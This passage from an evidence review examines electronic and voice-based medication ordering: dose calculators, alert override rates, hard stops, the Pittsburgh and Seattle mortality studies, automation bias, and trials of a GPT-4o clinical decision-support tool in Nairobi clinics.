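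The London participants made eight dose errors when using Touchdose, and seven of them arose outside the tool, where a calculator can't help. In five of the eight, the participant had missed a relevant detail about the patient in the written scenario. In another, the participant opened the wrong patient's record. Touchdose was not yet fully connected to the record system, so participants had to copy the recommended dose into the order by hand. One said this step felt "quite like error prone".

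### Whether speech or guidance prevents the errors

These two experiments show that a new ordering tool can greatly reduce errors without speech. They do not show that structured orders alone caused the reduction, because the commercial systems used for comparison already had them. The new tools also calculated doses in both experiments and suggested suitable drugs in the American one.

In the London study, none of the participants used Touchdose's function for searching by indication, and participants asked the developers to add information on allergies and kidney function. Touchdose therefore reduced errors without the doctor starting from the illness, and probably without any allergy check. The most likely explanation is that it found the right dosing advice and did the arithmetic. The American prototype changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its results how much each change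 contributed.

Speaking the order would not have prevented most of these errors. A doctor who doesn't know the maximum dose, or who forgets the second drug in a combined treatment for gonorrhoea, will make the same mistake whether speaking or typing. Speech could do more to prevent slips, such as mixing up similar drug names. The American researchers included two scenarios to provoke such mix-ups, one with hydroxyzine and hydralazine and the other with risperidone and ropinirole. Participants made three look-alike or sound-alike errors in 128 orders with the commercial systems and one in 128 with the prototype. Even if speech had prevented all three, the error rate with the commercial systems would have fallen only from 29.7% to about 27.3%, and speech might have caused other mix-ups.

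Speech might also help by making it easier to give the reason for a drug. The American researchers asked participants to include this reason, called the indication, but participants did so in only about 61% of orders with the commercial systems. A doctor who is already speaking could add "for her chest infection". Software could use those words to suggest a dose or flag an order for the wrong drug. This would combine speech with the kind of guidance that worked in the two experiments.

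A fair test would compare typed and spoken orders in the same system, each with and without guidance. If speech has only a small effect, the test would need far more orders to measure it. Suppose 28% of typed orders are wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 7%, as in London, researchers would need about 45 orders in each group (treating orders as independent and using the usual 5% significance level). To detect a fall to 24%, they would need about 1,900 in each group. If each participant placed ten orders, as in London, that would take about 380 people across both groups.

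## Studies of alerts, extra steps and time pressure

A warning or a confirmation question can prevent an error, but it can also cause harm. It delays the order, which matters if the patient is deteriorating. It can make a doctor forget the second drug they were about to order. If most warnings are needless, doctors get used to dismissing them and may miss an important one. If a step is annoying enough, they find a way around it, such as picking the override reason that is quickest to click.

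Nearly all the research on these problems covers typed or handwritten orders. Voice tools add steps, such as reading the order back, and may also give warnings aloud.

### When the software speaks the warning

A doctor can skim a warning on a screen, but has to listen to a spoken one in order, and the important part may come last. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reproduces a hospital warning about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. The warning is 79 words long, so software speaking 150 words a minute would take about 32 seconds to read it aloud. It could read a shorter version in less than six seconds: "She takes warfarin, and this antibiotic raises her risk of bleeding. Cancel or continue?" But this version leaves out when the combination is justified and how to get an exception.

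Other people may also hear the warning. In the ofloxacin example from Grenoble, it lists the patient's existing illnesses, which the person in the next bed has no right to know. The doctor's reply can be just as revealing. The hospital's software allowed the two drugs together if the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, and Penn Medicine cites patients with HIV as an example of people who may need both. A doctor who gave that reason aloud at the bedside might reveal that the patient has HIV.

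A patient who overhears the software mention a penicillin allergy can also help by explaining that the reaction was only an upset stomach, or that it put them in intensive care.

### How often clinicians override warnings

In 2023, clinicians overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy warnings examined in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. When the recorded reaction was life-threatening, they still overrode 98.5% of about 8,100 warnings and heeded only about 120. The 9,111 patients had an average of 11 warnings each, and more than half of the warnings were about opioids.

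*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites override rates of up to 90% for drug interaction alerts. It attributes these rates to warnings with little clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases.

High override rates don't necessarily mean that prescribers are making mistakes. The most common reactions behind the overridden allergy warnings were itching, rash and nausea. Opioids often cause itching and nausea in people who are not allergic to them, and a patient in severe pain may still need one. If only 1% of warnings concerned a real danger, a perfect prescriber would override the other 99%. These rates also can't replace the 50% chance of heeding a warning in the earlier worked example, because that figure applied only to patients with a true allergy.

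Someone has to review patients' records to find out how many overrides are appropriate, because the reasons clinicians select are a poor substitute. The most common reason, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", accounted for 42.8% of overrides. It may describe a real plan or just be a convenient option.

Clinicians can be much more receptive to narrowly targeted warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down some of these drugs slowly. Clinicians accepted 63% of the warnings overall, ranging from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care.

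Clinicians accepted only 40% of the warnings when the patient had taken one of these painkillers before, compared with 96% (912 of 949, calculated from the remaining figures) when the patient had not. A doctor whose patient has taken ibuprofen for years without trouble has some reason to doubt the warning, although the drug could still cause harm later. Some doctors may also have been renewing an old prescription without much thought.

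### Giving fewer warnings

Hospitals are also trying to reduce needless warnings with machine learning. Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses a commercial product called MedAware. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware gave almost 100 times fewer warnings than the hospital's older rules, and that its warnings were five times as clinically relevant and "caused over 8 times as many prescribing changes".

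This last figure could mean two things. If MedAware caused eight times as many changes in total, each of its warnings was about 800 times as likely to change an order, which is possible only if fewer than one in 800 of the old warnings had any effect. If it caused eight times as many changes per warning, which seems more plausible, the total number of changes fell by about 92%. That could still be an improvement if most of the lost changes were trivial, but the hospital would have to check that no important changes were lost.

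MedAware also finds problems that ordinary rules miss. At two academic medical centres in Boston, it gave 10,668 warnings, 68.2% of which the existing software would not have given. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a random sample of the warnings to be clinically valid. A hospital that replaced its rules with such a tool would therefore gain some useful warnings but might lose others.

Rules can also be accurate when they cover a narrow problem. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot randomised trial of warnings about two newer blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. The warnings depended on why the drug was prescribed, the patient's kidney function and interactions with other drugs. Incomplete data caused false warnings in 16 of 243 cases (6.6%).

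### A warning that blocked the order

If clinicians ignore warnings, a hospital can block the order instead. Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007. They chose the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole because it makes bleeding much more likely. Strom called it "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

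The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered the two drugs together, which was already hospital policy. In the other group, the software blocked the order. To get around this "nearly hard stop", the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia.

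The block appeared 194 times. Clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes in about 43% of these cases, compared with 86.5% of 148 equivalent cases in the control group, a reduction of roughly half. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians who met the block as 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure is the reduction in the odds, which exaggerates the difference here. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, so clinicians may have grown used to the block or learned how to get past it.

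Four patients in the group with the block had delays or gaps in treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The hospital's ethics board had originally objected that the control group would miss out, because the block seemed certain to work, but it later stopped the trial early.

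A review of the four patients' records found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The researchers don't know how much bleeding the block prevented, so they can't tell whether it did more good than harm. On the main measure, a doctor who gave up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed would count as a success, because the doctor did not reorder it within ten minutes.

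The delays were much longer than a phone call to the pharmacy would take, which suggests that some blocked orders were forgotten. A voice tool could reduce this risk by connecting the doctor to a pharmacist immediately and keeping the order on a list until someone resolves it. Even then, hospitals should block very few orders. Strom said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hard stops should be used "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of blocking an order for isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

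### Child deaths in Pittsburgh and Seattle

Delay can be more dangerous when a patient is critically ill. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (2005), Han, Carcillo and colleagues studied children transferred from other hospitals to a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, which introduced electronic ordering throughout the building in six days. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 transferred children died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

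The hospital had changed much more than how doctors entered orders. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, point out that staff could no longer send orders until a child had arrived and been registered. The hospital had also moved dispensing to a central pharmacy, and doctors were further from nurses while entering orders. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, add that doctors spent more time entering orders and that medicines took longer to reach patients.

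The season might also have contributed, because the five months ran from October to March. But MDedge reports that the link with mortality remained when the researchers compared matching five-month periods.

A Seattle children's hospital introduced the same software in 2003 and had a different result. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found that mortality in its intensive care unit fell from 4.22% in the 13 months before the introduction to 3.46% in the 13 months after. Among children transferred from elsewhere, it fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. Neither fall was statistically significant, and with only 284 transferred children, the study could have missed a sizeable change in either direction.

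Before the launch in Seattle, leaders from the two hospitals met to work out what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011). Using those lessons, the Seattle hospital prepared standard sets of orders so that doctors could enter them faster, kept a way to get medicines in an emergency without the software, and stressed that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face.

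In *Impact of CPOE on Mortality Rates*, seven experts concluded that the two studies were "almost non-comparable" because their designs and the hospitals' methods differed so much. The patients also differed. The Seattle study covered only intensive care, and before the change, its transferred children were more than three times as likely to die as those in Pittsburgh. Still, if the new system did cause deaths in Pittsburgh, the way the hospital introduced it is a more likely explanation than electronic ordering itself.

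The same caution applies to studies that found improvements. A later study at Stanford's children's hospital found that mortality fell after the hospital introduced electronic ordering. But according to Stanford Children's Health's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality*, one of the researchers said that the hospital had also changed its intensive care staffing and introduced rapid response teams.

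A voice tool could shorten one of the delays in Pittsburgh by letting a doctor speak an order while on the way to the patient. It would not help if the software still blocked orders for a child who had not yet arrived, or if the drug had to come from a distant pharmacy.

### Interruptions while prescribing

In *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018) shadowed 36 emergency doctors in Sydney for 120 hours. The observers saw 28 of them write 239 medicine orders on paper charts. A pharmacist who did not know when the doctors had been interrupted then checked the orders for errors.

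The orders contained 208 errors, of which 181 were procedural or legal, such as an unapproved abbreviation or a missing unit. The other 27 were clinical, such as the wrong dose or a drug that was unsafe for the patient. While prescribing, the doctors were interrupted 9.4 times an hour and spent a fifth of the time multitasking.

Doctors made 2.82 times as many clinical errors per order when they were interrupted (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 6.49), but interruptions had no clear effect on procedural errors. When doctors multitasked, they made 1.86 times as many procedural errors, with no clear effect on clinical errors. The researchers suggest that an interruption disrupts choosing the right drug more than writing an abbreviation because choosing a drug takes more thought.

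The study recorded only 27 clinical errors, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. It also found 16 times as many clinical errors after a poor night's sleep, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 56. Complicated patients may cause both more interruptions and more errors, which would make interruptions look more harmful than they are.

*Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments that found no effect on diagnosis. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, reviewed 19 studies and found only one that directly measured task errors. They concluded that the research does not show that distractions harm patients.

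The results also don't apply directly to warnings. Westbrook and colleagues counted an interruption when something, such as a colleague's question, made a doctor switch tasks. A warning about the drug the doctor is ordering concerns the same task, so it may be less disruptive.

Dictating orders could make outside interruptions harder to manage, because a doctor can't dictate while answering a nurse. Patient Safety Learning's *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion* summarises an earlier study in which emergency doctors delayed or never resumed many interrupted tasks. A voice tool should therefore save a half-finished order. It should also state the patient's name when the doctor resumes, because the doctor may have moved to another bedside.

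### When the software misses an error

Doctors can also rely on warnings too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice, or the absence of a warning, without checking. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested for this bias in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree (*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 2017).

Each student worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case had a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was clearly dangerous for that patient. In some cases the software gave no warnings, and the students knew this. In others, it correctly warned about the dangerous drug. In the rest, it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false warning about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check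 the built-in drug reference.

| Software | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warning | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong warning | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct warnings helped a great deal, but students did much worse with faulty software than with none. The experiment can't show how much of this harm came from the missing warning about the dangerous drug, because the false warning may also have distracted students from it. Experienced doctors might do better than students, but they might also be more used to relying on the software.

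These results allow a rough estimate of how good a check must be to do more good than harm. If the software warns about a share *p* of dangerous orders, the share that prescribers miss is:

missed = 0.083 × p + 0.778 × (1 − p)

This equals the 49.1% missed without warnings when *p* is about 0.41, so a check that catches fewer than four in ten dangerous orders could make prescribing less safe. The English hospitals in the ePRaSE test responded well to an average of 49.9% of risky orders. At that rate, prescribers would miss about 43%, only slightly fewer than without warnings. At Leapfrog's passing standard of 60%, they would miss about 36%. The estimate assumes that prescribers trust a poor system as much as the students trusted this one, but they may trust it less once they notice its mistakes.

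Interruptions made no significant difference in this experiment. The students were interrupted only once per case, while reading drug information, so conditions were much less demanding than in an emergency department.

In a further analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) looked at whether students had opened the reference page for the dangerous drug. Students opened it in 47.1% of cases without warnings but only 15.4% of cases with wrong warnings. When the software was wrong, students who opened the page still missed the danger 45.9% of the time, compared with 82.8% for those who did not.

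The team had also found that students who missed errors reported less mental effort than those who caught them, which suggests that they were relying on the software rather than struggling with too much information. A voice tool could encourage the same habit, because an order that takes one sentence feels easy and looking up a drug means leaving the conversation. The software could help by stating what it has checked, for example "I found no allergies on record, but nobody has asked her about them."

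### Watching prescribers read an allergy warning

In *Evaluating users' experiences of electronic prescribing systems in relation to patient safety*, Aufegger, Serou and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of ten London hospital doctors as they prescribed penicillin for a test patient with a penicillin allergy. The doctors often looked at the warning, and while it was on the screen they also looked at the patient's details, which suggests that they were comparing the two. A doctor who only hears the warning can't look back and forth between it and the patient's details.

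The study does not show whether doctors would heed the warning in practice. The task required them to click "OK" on it and then sign the prescription. They also knew that researchers were watching, and each doctor placed only one order, so they had no chance to tire of warnings.

The doctors gave the system a usability score of 39 out of 100, well below average. Ten other prescribers commented aloud as they placed the same kind of order. Pharmacists in this group said that people tend to close warnings without reading the detail, that a prescriber has to "read a lot" to work out that the patient is allergic to the drug, and that the warning could offer alternatives. All three complaints would be more serious with a spoken warning, because a long message or a list of alternatives takes longer to hear than to read.

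### The cost of an extra ten seconds

Measured ordering times depend on which tasks researchers include. In the students' simulator, the median was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a case with three medicines and 5 minutes 25 seconds for one with eight, or 55 and 41 seconds per medicine. These times include reading the case and checking drugs. In the eye-tracking sessions, a single order took a little over three minutes because the doctors also reviewed the patient's details and dealt with a warning. Physicians in the Grenoble trial averaged about 66 seconds per spoken session.

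Suppose a doctor places 40 orders on a ward round at 66 seconds each, which takes 44 minutes in total. Each warning leads to a spoken exchange that adds ten seconds. The extra time is:

extra time = number of orders × share that trigger a warning × 10 seconds

| | Warning on 1 order in 20 | Warning on 1 order in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on the round | 2 | 20 |
| Extra time | 20 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
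| Increase in ordering time | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| False warnings, if one order is dangerous and triggers a warning | 1 | 19 |

Even the higher rate adds less than four minutes. The 19 false warnings are probably a bigger problem, because the doctor learns from them that most warnings are false. If doctors heeded 80% of true warnings at the lower rate but only 40% at the higher one, the same check would stop 80 dangerous orders over 100 such rounds at the lower rate and 40 at the higher.

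Routine questions can take more time than warnings. If the software also reads back every order and waits for a reply, taking ten seconds each time, the round takes another 6 minutes 40 seconds. A doctor could check a written summary faster but might miss a wrong drug name on it. Reading aloud only the drug and dose would be a reasonable compromise, particularly for drugs with sound-alike names.

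The average also doesn't show which patients have to wait. Ten seconds hardly matters to a patient starting a cholesterol drug, but several ten-second exchanges could matter to a child in shock who needs five drugs at once. A voice tool therefore needs an emergency mode, like the one Seattle kept, that lets staff get the drug first and complete the record afterwards.

### Which warnings should interrupt

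A voice tool can interrupt the doctor, save a warning for the final summary or show it on the screen without comment. The choice should depend on how much harm is likely, how often the warning is right and whether the doctor might have a good reason to continue. One possible arrangement is:

| Type of problem | Example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Severe danger with almost no valid exceptions | Methotrexate every day for arthritis | Blocks the order and connects the doctor to a pharmacist |
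| Serious danger with some exceptions | Amoxicillin after a severe reaction to penicillin | Interrupts with one short sentence and shows the details on the screen |
| Risk that the doctor can manage | An interaction that calls for an extra blood test | Waits for the final summary |
| Minor or doubtful problem | An opioid after past nausea | Shows a note that needs no reply |

If several warnings concern one order, the software should speak only the most serious and show the rest.

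When a spoken warning would reveal a patient's illness or another medicine, the software could protect the patient's privacy by saying only "Please check the screen" and letting the doctor tap a reason for continuing. The doctor may then have to stop and pick up the phone, so hands-free ordering would not work for these patients.

A hospital could let a machine-learning model move a doubtful warning from speech to the screen, where the doctor and pharmacist can still see it. This could reduce alert fatigue, which a model that only adds warnings can't do, and it is safer than letting the model delete warnings, which may hide a real danger. Rules would still decide whether warnings about the most dangerous errors are spoken or shown on screen.

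Hospitals would need to test these choices, since doctors may not read notes on a small screen if the notes don't interrupt them. Hospitals should also follow up on orders that doctors cancel or abandon after a warning. The Philadelphia researchers found the delayed treatments because they looked for unintended effects every month. If they had only counted accepted warnings, they would have seen that the block was working but missed the delays.

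## Error rates in clinics with and without the new tools

*Effect of a voice recognition system on pediatric outpatient medication errors* (Migowa, Macharia and colleagues, 2018) is the closest thing to a direct test of how speech input affects prescribing errors. Doctors in the children's emergency department of a private, not-for-profit hospital in Nairobi wrote prescriptions by hand until the researchers gave them software that turned dictation into text. The study compared error rates before and after the change.

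### Dictated and handwritten prescriptions in Nairobi

Before the change, 889 of 1,196 handwritten prescriptions (74.3%) contained an error, compared with 329 of 501 dictated ones (65.7%) afterwards. The difference is 8.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.8 to 13.5 points if each prescription is independent of the others. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because one doctor may repeat the same mistake in many prescriptions, but chance alone is still unlikely to explain the difference.

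Other explanations are harder to rule out. The handwritten prescriptions came from the department's ordinary records. The dictated ones came from doctors who had agreed to take part and had trained with the software, and were for children whose families had given written consent. A doctor with a very sick child or a full waiting room might well have skipped the consent form and written by hand, which would leave the easier cases for dictation. The patients differed in at least one way, as girls made up 40% of the handwritten group and 56.9% of the dictated group.

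Koeck, Young and colleagues (2021) report in *Interventions to Reduce Medication Dispensing, Administration, and Monitoring Errors* that the software ran on a single computer, relied on voice profiles that each user had trained, and had no drug database, so it could not check an allergy or a dose. Yet Migowa and colleagues report that wrong doses fell more than any other error. The software can't have corrected them, so the fall must have come from clearer records, more careful doctors or different patients.

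The rate of dispensing errors did not fall. Koeck and colleagues reported 1,030 errors in 1,111 dispensing records (92.7%) before the change and 332 in 356 (93.3%) after it.

A 2013 thesis on the same project found errors in 86.1% of handwritten prescriptions and 69.3% of dictated ones. This drop of 16.8 points is almost twice the one in the later published paper. The two error rates for handwriting also differ by nearly 12 points, which is more than the entire drop in the paper. The researchers may have changed what they counted as an error or which prescriptions they included, so the measured benefit may depend heavily on these choices as well as on dictation itself.

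The thesis also reports that the share of dispensing records with no duration rose from 16.5% to 83.7%. A required duration field would have prevented this, whether staff spoke or typed.

The study is reasonable evidence that dictation can produce somewhat better prescriptions than handwriting, at least among willing and trained users. It provides no evidence that dictation is safer than typing, because no participants typed their prescriptions. Only 58% of participating staff preferred the software to handwriting.

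### What typed prescribing has achieved

Most hospitals considering a voice tool already have typed electronic prescribing or could buy it, so the voice tool needs to perform better than typing.

The largest reduction was in intensive care. *Medication Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Dionisi, Giannetta et al., 2022), a review of earlier reviews, cites a pooled analysis in which electronic ordering cut the risk of a prescribing error by 85%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 20% to 97%. The published Nairobi figures amount to a 12% cut, with an interval of about 5% to 18%. The two results come from very different patients and definitions of error, but they give no reason to think that dictation prevents more errors than typing.

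The interval is so wide because the pooled studies differed greatly. Their error rates ranged from 4.5% to 58.2% before electronic ordering and from 0% to 8.2% afterwards, and researchers defined and looked for errors in different ways. Another review that Dionisi and colleagues cover found five studies of electronic ordering in intensive care. Errors fell in three and rose in two. The increases were probably due to preset options that staff ignored or bypassed.

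The evidence for children is also mixed. *Medication Errors in Pediatrics* (2022) cites a review in which only half of the randomised trials of electronic prescribing found a significant reduction in medication errors. Some systems do not calculate a child's dose or check it against the maximum for the child's age and weight, which may partly explain the weaker results. A system that only makes prescriptions legible will not prevent most dosing errors of this kind.

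Researchers have measured harm to patients much less often than prescribing errors. Baysari and Raban (2019), in *The safety of computerised prescribing in hospitals*, concluded that electronic prescribing can greatly reduce errors but that its effects on patients were "not well studied". They also noted that the reduction depends on prescribers becoming proficient with the software. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) cites a review by Gohari and colleagues that found fewer errors and fewer adverse drug events when emergency departments used electronic ordering and decision support. This is encouraging, but after the rise in deaths in Pittsburgh, a hospital can't assume that its patients will benefit.

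Typed systems also leave many errors for people to catch. *Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting for Children and Young People* (2026) describes a children's hospital in Sydney where doctors already prescribed electronically. When pharmacists joined doctors in charting the medicines of children who arrived through the emergency department, they prevented one error for every two patients, and one high-risk or extreme-risk error for every three. Giving doctors an accurate list of the child's medicines also helped, but much less, and doctors often failed to reconcile the list with their orders.

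That result matters for voice tools because many of their designers hope to prevent errors by giving doctors the right information at the bedside. In Sydney, the information helped much more when a pharmacist shared responsibility for acting on it.

### A dose calculator on a London children's ward

Touchdose, the London tool that cut errors by about three-quarters in a simulation, has since been tested with real patients. *Evaluating the impact of an indication-based, patient-specific prescribing tool on prescribing errors* (2025) compares orders from before and after Touchdose was introduced in a children's emergency department and on a general children's ward. Reviewers checked 1,808 orders against the national children's formulary and local guidelines. They counted a dose as wrong if it was more than 10% outside the recommended range.

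| Setting | Wrong orders, standard practice | Wrong orders, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Children's ward | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Emergency department | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Both | 7.14% of 1,567 | 1.2% of 241 |

The fall in the error rate is large, but the 1.2% figure is based on only three wrong orders out of 241. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%, though even 3.6% is half the rate under standard practice.

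A bigger weakness is that use of the tool was not randomized. If prescribers used it mainly for common drugs with clear dosing advice, those orders would have contained fewer errors anyway. If they used it mainly for difficult doses, the comparison would understate the benefit. It is safer to compare all orders from before the launch with all orders after it, including those placed without the tool. If prescribers used the tool for 30% of orders and the other 70% kept the old error rate, the overall rate would fall from 7.1% to about 5.4%, a worthwhile improvement but much smaller than the headline figure.

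Errors with the tool arose when prescribers departed from its recommendations. Calandra Feather, who led the research, is clinical safety officer at Dosium, which makes Touchdose (Patient Safety Learning, 2025). Feather reports that clinicians "feel confident in the knowledge that nothing is missed". That confidence could become a problem if the tool misses something, as it did for the Australian students whose software gave the wrong warning.

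Prescribers used Touchdose without speech, but a spoken order could use the same calculator if the software captured the drug, the indication and the child's weight correctly.

### A language model that checks decisions during the visit

Large language models have also been used in live care, again in Nairobi. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the clinician's typed notes, diagnosis and prescriptions during the visit. The study took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship.

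The tool runs whenever the clinician finishes an important field and moves on. A green tick means the model has flagged no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician can still keep the original decision.

Penda's staff learned that the timing of the check is important. They first considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A voice tool that gives all its warnings at the final confirmation could cause the same problem if the doctor has already told the patient which drug to expect.

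A random half of the clinicians in each clinic had access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main study period, from March to mid-April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 12.7% fewer treatment errors (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%). Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented about one treatment error every 14 visits. These figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, compared with 49% of visits with it.

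These rates are high because treatment errors included missing referrals, follow-up plans and advice to the patient, as well as wrong drugs. Wrong drugs became less common, so some of the improvement was in prescribing.

The raters also had only the written record. A clinician who sees a prompt about follow-up may write down advice that they would otherwise have given without recording it, and the raters would then count one error fewer. When two raters judged the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement tends to hide a real effect rather than create a false one, but it makes the size of the effect uncertain. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

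In the first month of the rollout, clinicians had the software and some training, but treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, with a confidence interval from an 11.1% fall to a 3.0% rise. Penda then made the tool faster, sent colleagues to coach clinicians and showed each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert dropped from 35–40% to about 20%. It stayed near 40% among clinicians without the tool, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show.

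The raters found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the last treatment alert was red, 54.0% where it was yellow and 33.6% where it was green. Errors were less common when the alert was green, but clinicians could not take green as proof that the treatment was safe.

In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced reminders based on decision trees for a few common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, helped by other quality work during the same period. The language model's advantage was that it covered more than these few conditions.

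### A randomised trial of the same tool

Four days after the first study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a trial designed mainly to test whether AI Consult benefits patients. As reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety events such as an inappropriate prescription.

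| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with a fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Malaria drug despite a negative test or no test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |

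An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the tool. The raw percentage of treatment failures was slightly higher with the tool, but the odds ratio is adjusted for considerable differences between clinics and clinicians. One clinic, Zimmerman, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and only 401 to the group without it. After adjustment, the best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the data were also compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

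The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients, and its results make a large benefit unlikely. It also found no difference in prescribing, but the antibiotic and malaria comparisons included too few patients to rule out a substantial one. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run. Patients may have received cheaper antibiotics, fewer of them, or both.

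The quality of the records improved, as in the first study. Reviewers examined 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Treatment may have improved without any visible change in outcomes, because most primary care patients get better within two weeks whatever the clinician does. Clinicians may also have mostly written better notes. The trial can't show which explanation matters more.

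Clinicians often failed to act on good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Clinicians received no extra incentives to use the tool, unlike those in the first study.

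*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) found limited gains from such a system in African primary care. Clinicians fully removed a risk present in their initial notes in only 8.0% of visits, and in 12.1% of visits where they changed their notes.

Two other features of the trial may have hidden some benefit. Some clinicians in the comparison group may have used the tool during the earlier study and kept the habits they learned. In that study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the results appeared, and current models would probably give better advice. But a better model would not by itself fix the low uptake, and the panel already considered most of the alerts sound.

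All of this evidence concerns typed notes. No published study since 2025 appears to have measured prescribing errors in live care when clinicians speak their orders or approve orders drafted by an ambient tool. The closest evidence is still the Nairobi dictation study, which used a single computer and trained voice profiles.

### A trial that could isolate speech

A live trial could separate speaking from structuring and checking by assigning prescribers at random to six groups.

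| Form of the order | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Typed note | Dictation |
| Compulsory fields, warnings hidden | Typed form | Spoken dialogue |
| Compulsory fields, warnings shown | Typed form with warnings | Spoken dialogue with warnings |

The two columns differ only in whether clinicians speak their orders. The second row adds structure to the first, and the third adds checking. Warnings should appear on the same kind of screen in both columns. Otherwise, the trial could not separate the effect of speaking an order from the effect of hearing a warning.

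Because switching off allergy checks would be unethical, a hospital could fill the middle row by running them silently, as Penda did for its comparison group. It would send serious warnings straight to a pharmacist, who would stop the order before the drug reached the patient. A pharmacist would also enter free-text orders as structured orders and run the checks, so that those patients had the same protection. Researchers would count the errors present when the doctor signed each order.

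*Impact of internally developed electronic prescription on prescribing errors at discharge* describes an emergency department that built a low-cost typed prescription form in-house, with 166 common medicines and their strengths, doses, frequencies and durations.

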